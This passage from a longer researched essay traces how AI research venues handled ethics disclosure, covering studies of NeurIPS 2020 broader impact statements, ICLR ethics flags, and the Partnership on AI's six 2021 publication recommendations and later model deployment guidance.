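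Effort did not seem to affect acceptance either. Most respondents who spent less than an hour on their statement had their papers accepted. Authors with outside help seemed to have fewer rejections, but there were at most six of them, and Abuhamad and Rheault warned against drawing conclusions from so few.

Some of the comments were hostile. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one person wrote. Another called the statement "one more burden that falls on the shoulders of already overworked researchers". A third expected statements to become "pro forma with time", since authors could look at earlier years' papers for inspiration. Theorists complained that their work was so far from any application that they could only speculate, and others felt unqualified. But supporters valued the thinking involved, and one wrote that the requirement "forces researchers to reflect on the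 impact of their research".

Respondents rejected "broader impact" as the right way to frame the requirement by 56% to 44%. The split was similar for academics and industry researchers, and for people who had and had not submitted a paper. Postdoctoral and mid-career researchers liked the framing more than students and senior researchers did.

When Abuhamad and Rheault asked what would have helped most, 92% of respondents chose examples of statements. The program chairs had pointed authors to only a few. More examples might well have produced better statements, but they would also have given hurried authors more to copy. Prunkl and colleagues had already warned that overly prescriptive guidance would lead to boilerplate and too little guidance to poor writing.

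### Length and opt-outs

Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers on the conference's website and added each paper's subject area and its authors' institutions and countries. The dataset is public. It covers only accepted papers, about a fifth of submissions, and the statements in the rest may have been better or worse.

The finding that about 10% of authors opted out depends on how the researchers defined an opt-out. They assumed that any statement of more than 60 words was a real attempt and sorted the 361 shorter ones by hand. They found 74 of these ambiguous. One team wrote that its method "brings risk" and did not elaborate. The researchers counted 45 of the ambiguous statements as opt-outs, for a total of 185. The rate would have been about 7% if they had counted none of them and about 11% if they had counted all of them. The 60-word rule is a bigger weakness,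 because people can write 100 words without committing themselves to anything.

Half of the statements had 138 words or fewer. The mean was 169 words, or about seven sentences, close to the 191 words in an example NeurIPS gave authors. The shortest statements were just "Not applicable".

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which won one of the conference's best paper awards. The statement discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. The paper's contributions section names several of its 31 authors who worked mainly on these questions, and few university teams could assign that many people to such work. Ashurst and colleagues cite the GPT-3 statement as evidence that the requirement let authors treat ethical issues thoroughly. But OpenAI had been publishing its worries about misuse since February 2019, a year before NeurIPS announced the rule, and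 would probably have written much of this anyway.

Subject area made the biggest difference to what authors wrote. Authors opted out in about a quarter of papers on theory and on optimization (the mathematics of finding the best solution to a problem), compared with 2% of papers on applications and 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. Statements averaged 117 words in theory papers and 211 in papers on social aspects.

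This is roughly what one would expect from the rules, but the differences among application areas are more surprising. Statements in health papers averaged 265 words, and those in language processing papers averaged 223, excluding the GPT-3 paper. Statements in computer vision papers averaged only 166, although vision research leads directly to facial recognition and surveillance. Length is a poor measure of quality, but it is hard to argue that vision researchers had less to discuss.

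Companies and universities differed much less. University researchers alone wrote 61% of the papers, company researchers alone wrote 6%, and 32% had both kinds of affiliation. The opt-out rates were 11% for university papers, 7% for company papers and 9% for mixed ones. Only eight of the 122 company papers opted out, about five fewer than at the universities' rate, and chance could easily account for that difference. So company researchers were no more likely than academics to skip the statement, but these rates don't show whether employers influenced what they wrote, which Prunkl and colleagues had feared.

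Statements also differed in length by country, averaging 182 words for papers with only US affiliations and 135 for papers with only Chinese ones. Ashurst and colleagues suggest that attitudes to AI ethics may differ between the two countries, but also that writing in English is harder for some authors.

### Which harms and benefits they named

Priyanka Nanayakkara, Jessica Hullman and Nicholas Diakopoulos studied the content of the statements more closely, in a thematic analysis of a sample of 300. In such an analysis, researchers read the texts, develop a set of themes and label the passages that fit each one. Their themes covered how authors expressed consequences (how positive, specific or certain they were), which areas of life they thought their work would affect, and what they recommended for reducing harm. Ashurst and colleagues, who built on the analysis, report how often several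 areas came up:

| Area | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Bias | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Interpretability | 10% |
| Labour | 6% |

Only about 18 statements in the sample touched on work and jobs, although lost jobs had been one of Hecht and colleagues' main examples in 2018. Bias, privacy and robustness were already established research topics within machine learning, with their own technical literature. Authors seem to have thought first of the problems their colleagues were already working on.

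Ashurst and colleagues found much the same in the full set by counting words. "Privacy" appeared 403 times, "fairness" 243 times and "safety" 202 times. The most common word for an area of application was "medical", with 238 appearances, while "surveillance" had 79. The counts are imprecise because "bias", "robust" and "adversarial" are also ordinary technical terms in machine learning, and some of their hundreds of appearances may have nothing to do with society.

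Authors wrote more about benefits than about harms. Ashurst and colleagues counted synonyms of "positive" and found an average of 4.6 per statement, compared with 3.6 for "negative". Synonyms of "strength" outnumbered those of "limitation" by more than two to one. A fifth of the statements contained no synonym of "negative", though some of those were opt-outs. The researchers call the method a crude proxy. It misses an author who promises better healthcare without using a word like "positive", so it may understate how much more authors wrote about benefits.

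The close reading of the 300 statements supports the same conclusion. Some authors left out negative effects, some said there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly. Some wrote only about effects on their own technical field.

Ashurst and colleagues thought that many authors had misunderstood the task. Some may have confused the statement with the similar one in grant applications, which is mostly positive. Some considered only entirely new harms, or only effects within the next six months, and a few wrote about reproducibility. Others followed the suggestions in the conference's template almost point by point.

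### Generic and specific statements

In 2021 NeurIPS made the statement optional and asked authors to focus on negative effects. Liu and colleagues found statements in 768 of that year's papers and analysed a random sample of 231. The examples they quote show that authors answered the same request in very different ways.

One theoretical paper carried the generic statement that "we do not anticipate any potential negative societal impacts". A team working on clustering (sorting data into groups) accepted that such methods in general have problems with fairness and privacy, but did not expect its own work to add anything "beyond what is already known". Another paper warned of a serious danger, that people could use its algorithm to identify minorities and discriminate against them. It proposed ensuring that the method "cannot be used for any purpose that may have negative social impacts",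 but did not suggest how.

A team that hoped to work with hospitals wrote a more useful statement. The team acknowledged that an attacker might recover private information, listed technical settings that would reduce the risk, such as a deeper network, and explained why patients' privacy mattered most in its case. Another team said that training large models harms the environment and pointed to its own algorithm, which needs much less computing. But that algorithm was part of the paper's technical contribution, so the team may well have developed it for ordinary engineering reasons and only later presented it as a way to reduce harm.

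Concrete remedies were rare. Of the 231 statements, 26 (11%) proposed a way to reduce the harm, and only five (2.2%) reported that the authors had put one into practice. More often, authors told practitioners to take "care" or "caution" without much further guidance, treated the problem as one for their whole subfield, or left it to future work. In 33 statements they attributed the danger to malicious users, and in 41 to people who would apply the method in settings it was not meant for.

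Authors repeatedly named the same few harms, such as deepfakes, fake news and surveillance, and seldom considered how well-meaning users might do damage. In *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) had conjectured that researchers often miss harms because they fail to imagine them. The survey suggests another explanation, that people who spend under two hours on a section they expect nobody to consider will write down the first examples that come to mind. Tools and training should help if the cause is lack of imagination, but if it is lack of effort, authors also need a reason to use them.

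The same contrast appeared in 2026 in answers to the checklist that had replaced the statement. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) answered, "We do not believe that there are direct societal impacts of the work performed." *CausalFlow* (2026), a paper on why AI agents fail and how to repair them, listed safer use in education and healthcare as benefits and warned that someone could use the same analysis to probe a system for weaknesses. Two papers are too few to show whether answers had become better or worse.

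### Which of the predicted failures occurred

Prunkl and colleagues had listed six ways the requirement might go wrong. The table lists each alongside the evidence from the survey and the statements. Ashurst and colleagues themselves reported evidence only for poor quality and the trivialization of ethics.

| Predicted failure | Evidence | Did it happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, biased or speculative statements | Many short statements; more about benefits than harms | Yes, often |
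| Trivialization of ethics | Most surveyed authors spent under two hours | Probably |
| Resentment among researchers | Hostile comments in the survey and on social media | Yes, but nobody knows how widely |
| A false sense of security | No study tested how readers reacted | Unknown |
| Unintended messages about responsibility | Most surveyed authors worked without outside help; in 2021, many passed responsibility to others | Partly |
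| Division of the field | Opinions split, but not between companies and universities | Not in the way predicted |

Prunkl and colleagues worried that the requirement would unintentionally suggest that individual researchers were the best judges of their own work's effects, and that ethics was a formality to complete at the end. UK Research and Innovation, a British funding body, had dropped its separate impact section because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project. NeurIPS put the statement at the end of the paper, outside the page limit, which gave authors room for a long discussion but also made the statement easy to treat as an afterthought.

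Liu and colleagues suggested that an author who writes in paper after paper that the harm depends on malicious users or careless practitioners may come to believe it. The exercise could then strengthen the attitude it was meant to change. This worry is reasonable, but they inferred it from the wording of the statements and did not measure what any author believed before or after writing one.

Ashurst and colleagues found some evidence of two of the benefits that Prunkl and colleagues had hoped for, reflection by authors and a shared sense of the main issues. As evidence of reflection, they cite the fact that 90% of authors, and 75% of those in theory, did not opt out. That is a generous reading, since an author who wrote 61 words of any kind was not counted as opting out. The comments from survey respondents who valued the exercise are better evidence, though there were few of them. Ashurst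 and colleagues did not claim to have found evidence that the statements had helped anyone foresee harms or act on them.

### Whether writing a statement changed any research

None of these studies could show that a statement had changed a project or prevented any harm, because they relied only on finished texts and people's recollections. A team that dropped a dangerous experiment would have had no reason to mention it in the paper, and an abandoned project would not have produced a paper.

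NeurIPS made the rule's effect even harder to measure by applying it to everybody at once. Researchers would need to compare those who had to write a statement with a similar group who did not. The chairs could have created such a group by requiring statements from a random half of authors, but organizers trying to establish a norm have little reason to exempt half the field from it.

Timing alone makes it unlikely that the requirement had a large effect in 2020. Authors had less than four months' notice, so many must have chosen their projects before they knew about it. If such a requirement works at all, it may do so mainly by making people think about next year's project, but NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section before the 2021 papers arrived.

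The change in 2021 gives a rough test of whether the habit had taken hold, and a large share of authors stopped writing statements once they were optional. Liu and colleagues found them in only 32.9% of papers that year, although about 90% of accepted papers had contained a real or apparent attempt the year before. The true share in 2021 may be somewhat higher, because their software searched for phrases such as "broader impact" and "societal impact" and could have missed other discussions. They read a dozen of the 1,566 papers it had not selected and found no missed discussions, but so small a check cannot rule out a miss rate of about a fifth. That would raise the total to just under half, still well below the 2020 figure. Space may also explain some of the fall, because discussions of harm now counted towards the page limit, although NeurIPS had added a page to compensate.

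Later studies have mostly described further sets of statements. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) presents 1,580 ethics statements from language-technology papers published in 2022 and 2023. It labels 1,317 ethical concerns in them and finds that the 2023 statements were shorter on average. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of a much smaller field, concludes that researchers there seldom write such statements and, when they do, often fail to engage with the ethics of their work. It proposes that audio conferences require a statement a week before the paper is due so that it is not an afterthought, though a week is only enough time to improve the statement, not to redesign the study.

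The closest anyone has come to measuring changes in research is a study of a different mechanism, the flags that reviewers at ICLR, another large machine learning conference, can use to send a paper to ethics review. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to flagged papers once the reviewers no longer had power over them. They used ICLR because it publishes all submissions and their reviews, including those for rejected papers. From 47,893 submissions they identified 2,498 with a flag, of which 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. They searched for later public versions of these papers, read each possible match, and confirmed 446.

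For each pair of versions, the team compared the part of the research that the reviewer had objected to. In 217 pairs they found no change related to the concern. In another 153, the authors had mainly changed how they described or discussed it. The remaining 76 pairs, or 17%, showed a change in the research itself, such as an added safety test, a new consent procedure or the removal of information that identified people.

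Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. In most of these cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, so a new set of reviewers might well not raise it. The team invited the papers' authors to interviews, and three accepted. One, who compared peer review to a "coin flip", had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

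The 17% could be too high or too low as a measure of the flags' influence. Some of the 76 teams may have changed their methods for unrelated reasons, and the study had no comparison group of unflagged papers. But about three-quarters of the rejected or withdrawn papers had no confirmed later version, and Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that some authors may have given up a project because of the flag, which would be the largest change. Their sample also leaves out accepted papers, whose authors had the most reason to do as reviewers asked.

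A flag should be more effective than a broader impact statement because another person has found a specific problem and the authors have to respond before the decision on their paper. In a statement, authors choose which problems to mention, and at NeurIPS in 2020 they risked little by mentioning none. If most flagged authors in the sample didn't change their methods, then probably few unflagged authors changed theirs because of a statement they wrote. This is an inference from flags to statements, and it doesn't cover researchers who quietly choose a different project after years of writing statements.

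Nishi and colleagues recommend that conferences require authors to disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit, and review the ethics of projects while authors can still change them. In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Hullman had also hoped to make authors think about impacts sooner. She noted that authors often write the related work section early, when they might still adjust their plans if they found a problem, but she doubted that this would make much difference in many cases.

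## 2019–2021: the Partnership on AI's six recommendations

In March 2019, nearly a year before NeurIPS announced its broader impact statement, the Partnership on AI (PAI) and OpenAI hosted a dinner about whether AI researchers should review their work for possible misuse before publishing it. Many of the guests said that people can shape a technology's effects more easily while designing it than after finishing it, a conclusion Hullman and Nishi's team would also reach. PAI continued the discussion for two years and published six recommendations in May 2021.

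### The dinner with OpenAI

*When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) says that OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2's weights inspired the dinner. In groups, the guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. Each group discussed whether to publish the paper, code, training data and trained model from a hypothetical breakthrough, such as one in video synthesis or in finding software flaws automatically. One of PAI's working groups ran the same exercise at its own meeting.

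The players doubted that one company alone could keep a result from the public, because another laboratory might publish something similar within a few months or years. They found it more useful to ask what defenders could do with a delay. That depended on how long a defence would take to build and whether a few central organizations could install it after a private warning. Several players also thought a leak to the press could force a company to decide before it was ready.

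Afterwards the hosts surveyed 20 AI researchers, a sample they called unscientific. Some thought openness was best in almost all cases, some favoured a review before publication, and others wanted to share results within trusted groups. Leibowicz and colleagues gave no exact numbers but described each group as significant. The researchers agreed that if the field restricted openness, everyone should use the same rules. Even someone who opposed every restriction could accept that, so the agreement did little to resolve their differences over openness.

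A 2019 commentary in Lawfare cited the PAI event as a sign that OpenAI was already influencing other organizations. The event is weak evidence of that, since OpenAI co-hosted it.

### Draft questions and release options

The Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms Research Fellow*, a 2020 job advertisement, lists coordination problems and a lack of resources as the two main obstacles to responsible publication.

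PAI tried to supply some of the resources itself by posting a draft list of questions on its project page for researchers to consider before publishing. It wanted them to imagine regretting, a year later, that they had published, and then to imagine regretting that they had not. They were also to consider how a science fiction author would turn the work into a dystopian story, how much it would cost to adapt the system to a harmful purpose, and how soon another group would make the same discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe's argument implies that researchers should leave that last estimate out of the decision.

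The page also sorted ways of delaying publication by what ends the delay:

- In a delayed release, the team waits until it is satisfied that safeguards are in place.
- In a staged release, it publishes weaker versions first and watches what happens.
- In an "evented" release, it waits for an outside event, such as another group coming close to publishing similar work.
- In a timed release, it announces the publication date in advance.
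- With periodic evaluation, it announces only a date on which it will reconsider.

Outsiders can check a timed release most easily, because everyone knows the date. A delayed release gives the team the most discretion, and a company could use it to protect a product indefinitely.

PAI illustrated the coordination problems with short scenarios. In one, a company delays a release to work on safeguards, and a competitor uses the time to launch a similar system without them. In another, a team decides that publishing its training data would be irresponsible, and a conference rejects the paper under a data-sharing rule meant to protect research integrity.

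Researchers who delay publication also risk losing credit for a discovery. PAI's first idea was for them to publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the paper from the hash, but once the paper is public, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the same text existed when the hash was published. The hash doesn't show whether the work is good, which employers also want to know.

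PAI therefore sketched a second procedure that kept peer review. Authors would tell reviewers that they might want to delay publication and ask for the reviewers' opinion. If the conference or journal accepted the paper, the authors could ask it to hold publication until a set date, and withdraw the paper if it refused. They would then record the paper in a log of delayed publications that they could show to employers. This would give young researchers something to put on a CV, but several reviewers would have read the dangerous result.

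In a feedback form, the Partnership on AI (PAI) asked people to rate 13 possible projects on a scale that started at "actively harmful". The projects included an interactive risk tool, a steering committee of experts, a platform for reviewing the risks of one another's papers, and a campaign for government regulation of AI publication. One of the more modest projects, a paper suggesting best practices, became PAI's main product.

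### The Montreal consultations

The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) came out of two public meetings the institute held with the Partnership on AI on 13 and 20 May 2020. The institute wanted every conference to require impact statements. It also wanted researchers to publish the results they expected, including the social effects, before starting a project, much as many psychologists now register their studies in advance. That would have dealt with the timing problem that weakened the NeurIPS statement.

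Its most specific proposal was for reviewers to score each paper's risks. They would use a list of risks, each weighted by how bad its consequences could be. Each reviewer would rate the likelihood of each relevant risk from 0 to 5, multiply each rating by that risk's weight and add up the results. If the average total across reviewers exceeded a threshold, the publisher could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or publish it under stricter requirements.

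This arithmetic has two problems. First, averaging can mask the judgement of the one reviewer who understands the danger. Suppose a paper on face swapping carries a risk of harassment, with a weight of 8, and of fraud, with a weight of 6. A reviewer who knows about faked videos rates their likelihood at 4 and 2, for a score of 44. If two reviewers who know less about the subject arrive at 20 and 14, the average is 26, and the paper passes a threshold of 30. Second, trivial risks can add up to a failing score. A paper with ten risks, each with a weight of 1 and a likelihood of 5, would score 50 and fail. The institute acknowledged that its procedure could wrongly classify a model as low-risk and suggested that publishers track their errors over time.

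The Montreal AI Ethics Institute listed seven possible drawbacks of stricter norms. One was a "black market", in which researchers whose papers are rejected publish elsewhere and escape mainstream criticism. The institute thought this unlikely because researchers need reputable publications to advance their careers. Most academics do, but a company can publish on its blog, and most authors can post a preprint before peer review.

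The institute was more persuasive about abuse of the norms. People with a financial interest in a system could suppress unwelcome findings about it and call this responsible release. Reviewers could also exaggerate the harms of work by marginalized researchers. As a safeguard, the institute proposed that publishers keep a public list of rejected papers, with reasons. But listing papers rejected as dangerous would point criminals to promising ideas, which is the attention hazard that Ovadya and Whittlestone had described.

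### The workshop at NeurIPS

PAI's Rosie Campbell helped organize a workshop on the broader impacts of AI research, held online on 12 December 2020 as part of the NeurIPS conference. Her co-organizers were Carolyn Ashurst, Deborah Raji, Solon Barocas of Microsoft and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

The organizers of the NeurIPS 2020 workshop described on its website a field divided over that year's new rules. Some people saw the rules as a crucial first step toward protecting populations at risk. Others worried that AI researchers were poorly placed to judge the effects of their work, and that judging them well might take different expertise and other people's involvement. Raji and Roger Grosse had had much the same disagreement in February. The organizers asked for papers on the strengths and limits of the impact statement, and for ideas about who else should take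 part in ethical decisions.

Ashurst and colleagues gave most of the day to six panel discussions, because they thought social media was often a poor place to disagree productively about the subject. One panel, on language models, brought together Miles Brundage, who had helped announce GPT-2, and Bryan McCann, formerly of Salesforce, which had released CTRL without a delay. The organizers also accepted 15 papers, including Abuhamad and Rheault's survey, so PAI had some evidence of how authors had reacted to the NeurIPS rule before finishing its own recommendations.

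### What PAI recommended

The Partnership on AI (PAI) published *Managing the Risks of AI Research* on 6 May 2021. Campbell led the writing, with help from people at companies, universities and nonprofits. The disagreements of 2019 persisted. PAI reported that some researchers still considered the effects of their work outside their remit, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. People who agreed on the goal often disagreed strongly about how to balance open inquiry against possible harm. PAI decided that AI was advancing too fast for the field to wait for a consensus.

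PAI counted papers, blog posts and open-source code as publication. It used the term "downstream consequences" instead of "broader impacts", which some NeurIPS authors had taken to mean only harms and others to include research ethics and integrity.

The Partnership on AI (PAI) addressed two of its six recommendations to individual researchers, two to research leaders, and two to conferences and journals. A hypothetical team that has invented a new way to swap people's faces in videos shows how all six would work, though PAI itself mentions face swapping only briefly, under the first recommendation.

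**1. Researchers should disclose more in their papers.** They should do this even if the conference does not ask for it. PAI wanted every paper to explain its contribution and motivation, its possible downstream consequences and the computing power it used. The face-swapping team would say whether its method was new or a small improvement on an old one. It could name digital effects in films as a legitimate use, discuss non-consensual deepfakes as a likely abuse, and point to software that detects manipulated video. Reporting the computing power helps other researchers repeat the work and estimate its environmental cost. It also shows who could copy the method. If one graphics card is enough, the team has to worry about far more people than if training takes a data centre. (A would-be abuser can read the same figure, of course.)

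**2. Researchers should make discussion of consequences normal.** They might hold a seminar, ask a supervisor about possible uses, or talk to people in other disciplines. They could also try design fiction, which means imagining a future product to explore its effects. The face-swapping team could invite a lawyer who represents victims of faked pornography. PAI did not expect researchers to foresee everything, but said they would slowly get better with practice.

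**3. Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier.** They could set up a formal approval process or ask regular questions, with more thorough reviews for high-stakes work. The leader of the face-swapping project, for example, could ask at the start whether the method has to work from a single photograph. A film studio can record an hour of footage with a cooperative actor, and a method that needed that much would be harder to use against a stranger. Such a change is hard to make once the paper is ready. PAI noted that some companies already had internal reviews but rarely made the details public. Universities generally had none apart from their institutional review boards. PAI had also warned on its project page that researchers would avoid a slow process and that small organizations might not be able to afford an elaborate one. It suggested letting low-risk work through quickly.

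**4. Research leaders should commend people who point out harm.** A student who shows that the new face swaps fool existing detectors has made an important discovery, but colleagues may see it only as a threat to the paper. Researchers fear losing funding, having a paper rejected, facing public anger, or being beaten to publication during a long review. PAI wanted leaders to publicly praise people who raise these problems, but it did not propose a prize or a rule about promotion. Hecht and colleagues had taken nearly the opposite approach in 2018, suggesting that researchers who repeatedly chose harmful projects should find it harder to get jobs.

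**5. Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review.** Reviewers would judge a paper's discussion of consequences roughly as they judge its coverage of earlier literature. If the face-swapping method works live on video calls, and the paper offers only a stock paragraph about fake films, reviewers should lower their assessment and explain why. This was stricter than the 2020 NeurIPS rule, under which a poor statement could not by itself get a paper rejected. PAI also wanted publishers to consider giving authors extra space.

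**6. Conferences and journals should review risky papers separately.** A panel from several disciplines would consider papers that were good enough to accept but flagged as a significant risk. It would first look for a way to publish the work in some form, by cutting details, staging the release or restricting the code to vetted people. For the face-swapping paper, it might approve the full text but ask the team to share the trained model only with film studios and researchers who build detectors.

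The project began with a dinner about withholding a model, but nearly all of the recommendations in its white paper are for people to disclose and discuss more. Only the sixth deals directly with withholding anything, and PAI thought publishers should rarely need to do so if teams reduced risks in advance.

### How much to write

PAI's recommendations could have led thousands of papers to repeat the same paragraph. All research on more accurate facial recognition, for example, carries some risk of helping surveillance, whatever the technique. To avoid this repetition, PAI's rule of thumb was for authors to write in proportion to their contribution. A team that had made a small improvement could cite someone else's thorough discussion and add a sentence or two about what its own work changed, while a team with a major breakthrough should write much more.

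The clustering team told NeurIPS in 2021 that its work added no harm "beyond what is already known." Under this rule, that answer would have been acceptable if the team had cited a good discussion of the known harms. The rule would also save time and concentrate effort on results that nobody has thought about yet.

Its weakness is that a small technical step can have a large effect. If a second team makes the face-swapping method run on an ordinary phone, reviewers may see a routine engineering improvement, but millions of people could then use the method. PAI acknowledged in a footnote that an incremental advance could push a technology with well-known harms past a tipping point. It would leave most such cases to the separate review, since asking authors to list familiar harms again achieves little. But when the contribution itself is to make something vastly easier to do at scale, PAI wanted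 the authors to discuss that too.

This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on an ordinary reviewer to see the danger in a paper whose authors have written two sentences and a citation. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute had proposed stricter requirements for riskier work, whatever the size of the contribution, which would catch the phone version more reliably. But reviewers already judge contributions, and they have no agreed way to measure risk. PAI did let them consider other factors, such as how close the work was to a high-stakes application.

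The rule resembles Evans's defence of the horsepox paper, which was that the paper told specialists nothing new. The rule is safer because it governs the length of the discussion and leaves the decision to publish to the panel. But authors and reviewers could easily assume that a paper that needs little discussion also needs little scrutiny.

### Honest authors and harmful papers

PAI's other main choice was to have reviewers judge how well a paper discusses its possible harms, under the fifth recommendation, and to leave the decision about whether it is too harmful to publish to the panel in the sixth. The face-swapping team could therefore earn full credit for discussing deepfakes frankly and still have to keep its model private. A team with a harmless method and a careless discussion would lose credit with the reviewers but would not go before the panel.

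One reason for this was expertise, since a specialist in computer vision who can't predict how harassment will spread can still tell whether authors have taken the question seriously. The other was candour, since authors would stop describing harms if reviewers rejected papers because of them. PAI "strongly" cautioned against basing the decision only on the severity of the risks authors had identified, and reminded reviewers that authors might have missed other important risks.

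Hullman had raised the same problem in December 2020, and PAI's separation partly addresses it. A panel that looks for risks independently will sometimes find one that an author left out, which makes omitting risks less attractive. But a reviewer who learns of a danger from the statement will probably flag the paper, so an author who is confident that the panel would miss the danger still does better by not mentioning it.

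### The risks PAI saw in its own advice

PAI devoted a chapter to how its recommendations might go wrong. The chapter grouped concealment and roadmaps for misuse together as perverse incentives, but the table lists them separately.

| Danger | How it might arise | PAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Extra work for busy authors and overstretched reviewers | Try the recommendations and adjust them; build a database of expert reviewers |
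| Resentment | Slow, opaque or superficial rules | Give guidance and examples, explain decisions, win over senior leaders |
| False security | People believe they have covered every risk | Keep reflecting as the research changes, instead of assessing it once |
| Concealment | Authors hide serious harms to avoid rejection | Never rely only on the author's own list of risks |
| Roadmaps for misuse | Published discussions give malicious people ideas | Require the discussion for review but cut parts before publication |
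| Lost openness | Researchers avoid projects without an obvious benefit, or withhold too much | Restrict publication only in rare cases |
| Differing values | People and cultures weigh harms differently | Hold more open discussions; use human rights law as a common reference |

The recommendations are weakest on the time and money that expert review requires. A database makes experts easier to find but doesn't give them more time, and PAI noted that conferences generally do not pay reviewers. Many of the outside experts PAI wanted, such as people from affected communities, have no employer who would count reviewing as part of their job.

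The remedies also conflict with each other. A short exercise takes little effort and annoys few people, but it is the kind most likely to create false security. Most of the NeurIPS authors in Abuhamad and Rheault's survey had spent under two hours on their statements, so they probably hadn't reflected much. Cutting the discussion before publication protects against misuse, but then other researchers can't cite it, and PAI's rule about contribution depends on authors citing one another's discussions.

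PAI foresaw that companies might write at length about minor problems to distract from risks in their core business. The separate panel does little to prevent this, because it sees only the papers a company chooses to submit.

PAI favoured wide publication in most cases, partly because it lets other people find and study the harms. It also acknowledged that society has benefited in many ways from basic research with no obvious application, and that reviewers might wrongly reject harmless work.

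### Who acted on the recommendations

Within two weeks, the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* published an editorial, *How to be responsible in AI publication* (2021), that called the white paper's advice timely. According to *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (Srikumar, Finlay and colleagues, 2022), the editorial also announced that authors would have to include an ethical statement if their research involved identifying individuals and related sensitive data.

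Partnership on AI's *White House OSTP and NSF RFI Response National AI Research Resource* (2021) told the US government that *Nature Machine Intelligence* had endorsed PAI's recommendations. The endorsement was not fully independent, since Liesbeth Venema of the journal was among the white paper's main contributors. The journal's rule was also narrower than PAI's fifth recommendation, because it depended on a paper's subject and not on the size of its contribution. A facial recognition study would need a statement, while a paper on a new text generator like GPT-2 might not.

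Other changes from the same period resemble the recommendations, but it is not clear that they resulted from them. NeurIPS already had a separate ethics review in 2020, and in March 2021 it announced its paper checklist, which the white paper cites. Stanford University began requiring AI researchers who apply for certain funding to identify risks to society and explain how their research design will reduce them. This is close to the third recommendation because the review takes place before the research, and the university can withhold funding.

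Meta's release of its language model OPT in May 2022 followed much of the advice to individual researchers. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) reported in *OPT* that they had used 992 graphics processors, and estimated that the model's carbon footprint was a seventh of GPT-3's. They also published their code and a logbook of the problems they met during training. Anyone could download the models with up to 66 billion parameters, but Meta offered the largest, with 175 billion, only on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industrial laboratories. Zhang and colleagues justified sharing so much by arguing that the research community as a whole should define the risks of such models and could do so only if it had models to study.

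In December 2022 Srikumar and colleagues, a group of eleven including three PAI staff members, wrote that most conferences and journals had yet to start any ethics review. They singled out the leading computer vision conferences, which are closer to applications than NeurIPS but had no such process. The face-swapping team would probably have submitted its paper to one of these conferences.

In their article, they asked for more research on whether ethics reviews work, more experiments with different kinds of review, and regular meetings where organizers could compare results. They thought conferences might find it easier to start with a voluntary process, so that authors could practise without a reason to game the rules. Experience at NeurIPS suggests that making the process voluntary reduces participation, since a large share of authors there stopped writing statements once they were optional.

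PAI had already brought some of the organizers together. In February 2022 it held a workshop with CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society. The resulting report, CIFAR, Partnership on AI and Ada Lovelace Institute's *A Culture of Ethical AI* (2022), offered conference organizers five ideas:

- Combine checklists with open-ended impact statements, because a checklist prompts people to start thinking but can keep them from looking beyond its questions.
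- Train authors and reviewers through exercises instead of lectures.
- Invite people affected by AI systems to speak, and help pay their costs.
- Give awards to papers that are both technically excellent and ethically sound.
- Let authors revise and resubmit, or submit throughout the year.

The awards would have given PAI's fourth recommendation the concrete reward it lacked. Allowing authors to revise and resubmit looks even more useful. At a conference with one deadline, reviewers who want a missing safety test can only reject the paper or trust the authors to add the test later, whereas a journal can wait for the result. Participants thought training would depend on money from conference sponsors. The three organizations presented all of these ideas as options for organizers to try.

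### From research papers to deployed models

The white paper had observed that in AI there is often no clear line between publishing research and launching a product. After 2022, PAI's work dealt mainly with product launches. In October 2023, shortly before a British government summit on AI safety, it released *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. A foundation model is a large model, trained on a great deal of data, that other people can build into many applications. According to PAI, OpenAI and Microsoft were among the organizations that helped write the guidance. PAI invited public comments until 15 January 2024.

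The guidance is for organizations that provide models. A provider describes its model on a website and gets a list of recommended practices. According to LatticeFlow's *PAI / Foundation Model Deployment*, the guidance combines several levels of capability with four types of release and gives baseline and enhanced practices for each combination. By November 2024 PAI had also published versions for particular cases. One covers the open release of general-purpose models. Two others cover "frontier" models, the most advanced kind. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) deals with restricted release, and a companion version deals with models that a company uses inside its own products without releasing them.

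Under PAI's 2021 recommendations, an author's duties grew with the paper's contribution. A provider's duties now depend instead on what the model can do and who can access it. This approach resembles the risk levels that PAI suggested but never worked out for research papers. It suits models better because a provider can test a model's abilities before release and always knows how it plans to release it. A powerful model also gets full attention even if it copies somebody else's system.

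Openly released models posed a harder problem, because the original developer loses control once other people have the weights. The Partnership on AI (PAI) responded by spreading responsibility along what it calls the value chain, the series of organizations that build, adapt and distribute a model. In *PAI Response to NTIA RFC Open Foundation Models* (2024), a submission to a US government agency, it argued that open models should face special measures only where necessary to address additional risk they pose. PAI had used a similar idea in 2021, when it relied on the marginal increase in capability to decide what authors should write about. Mistakes in estimating marginal risk would matter more in 2024, because PAI was using it to decide which safeguards were justified.

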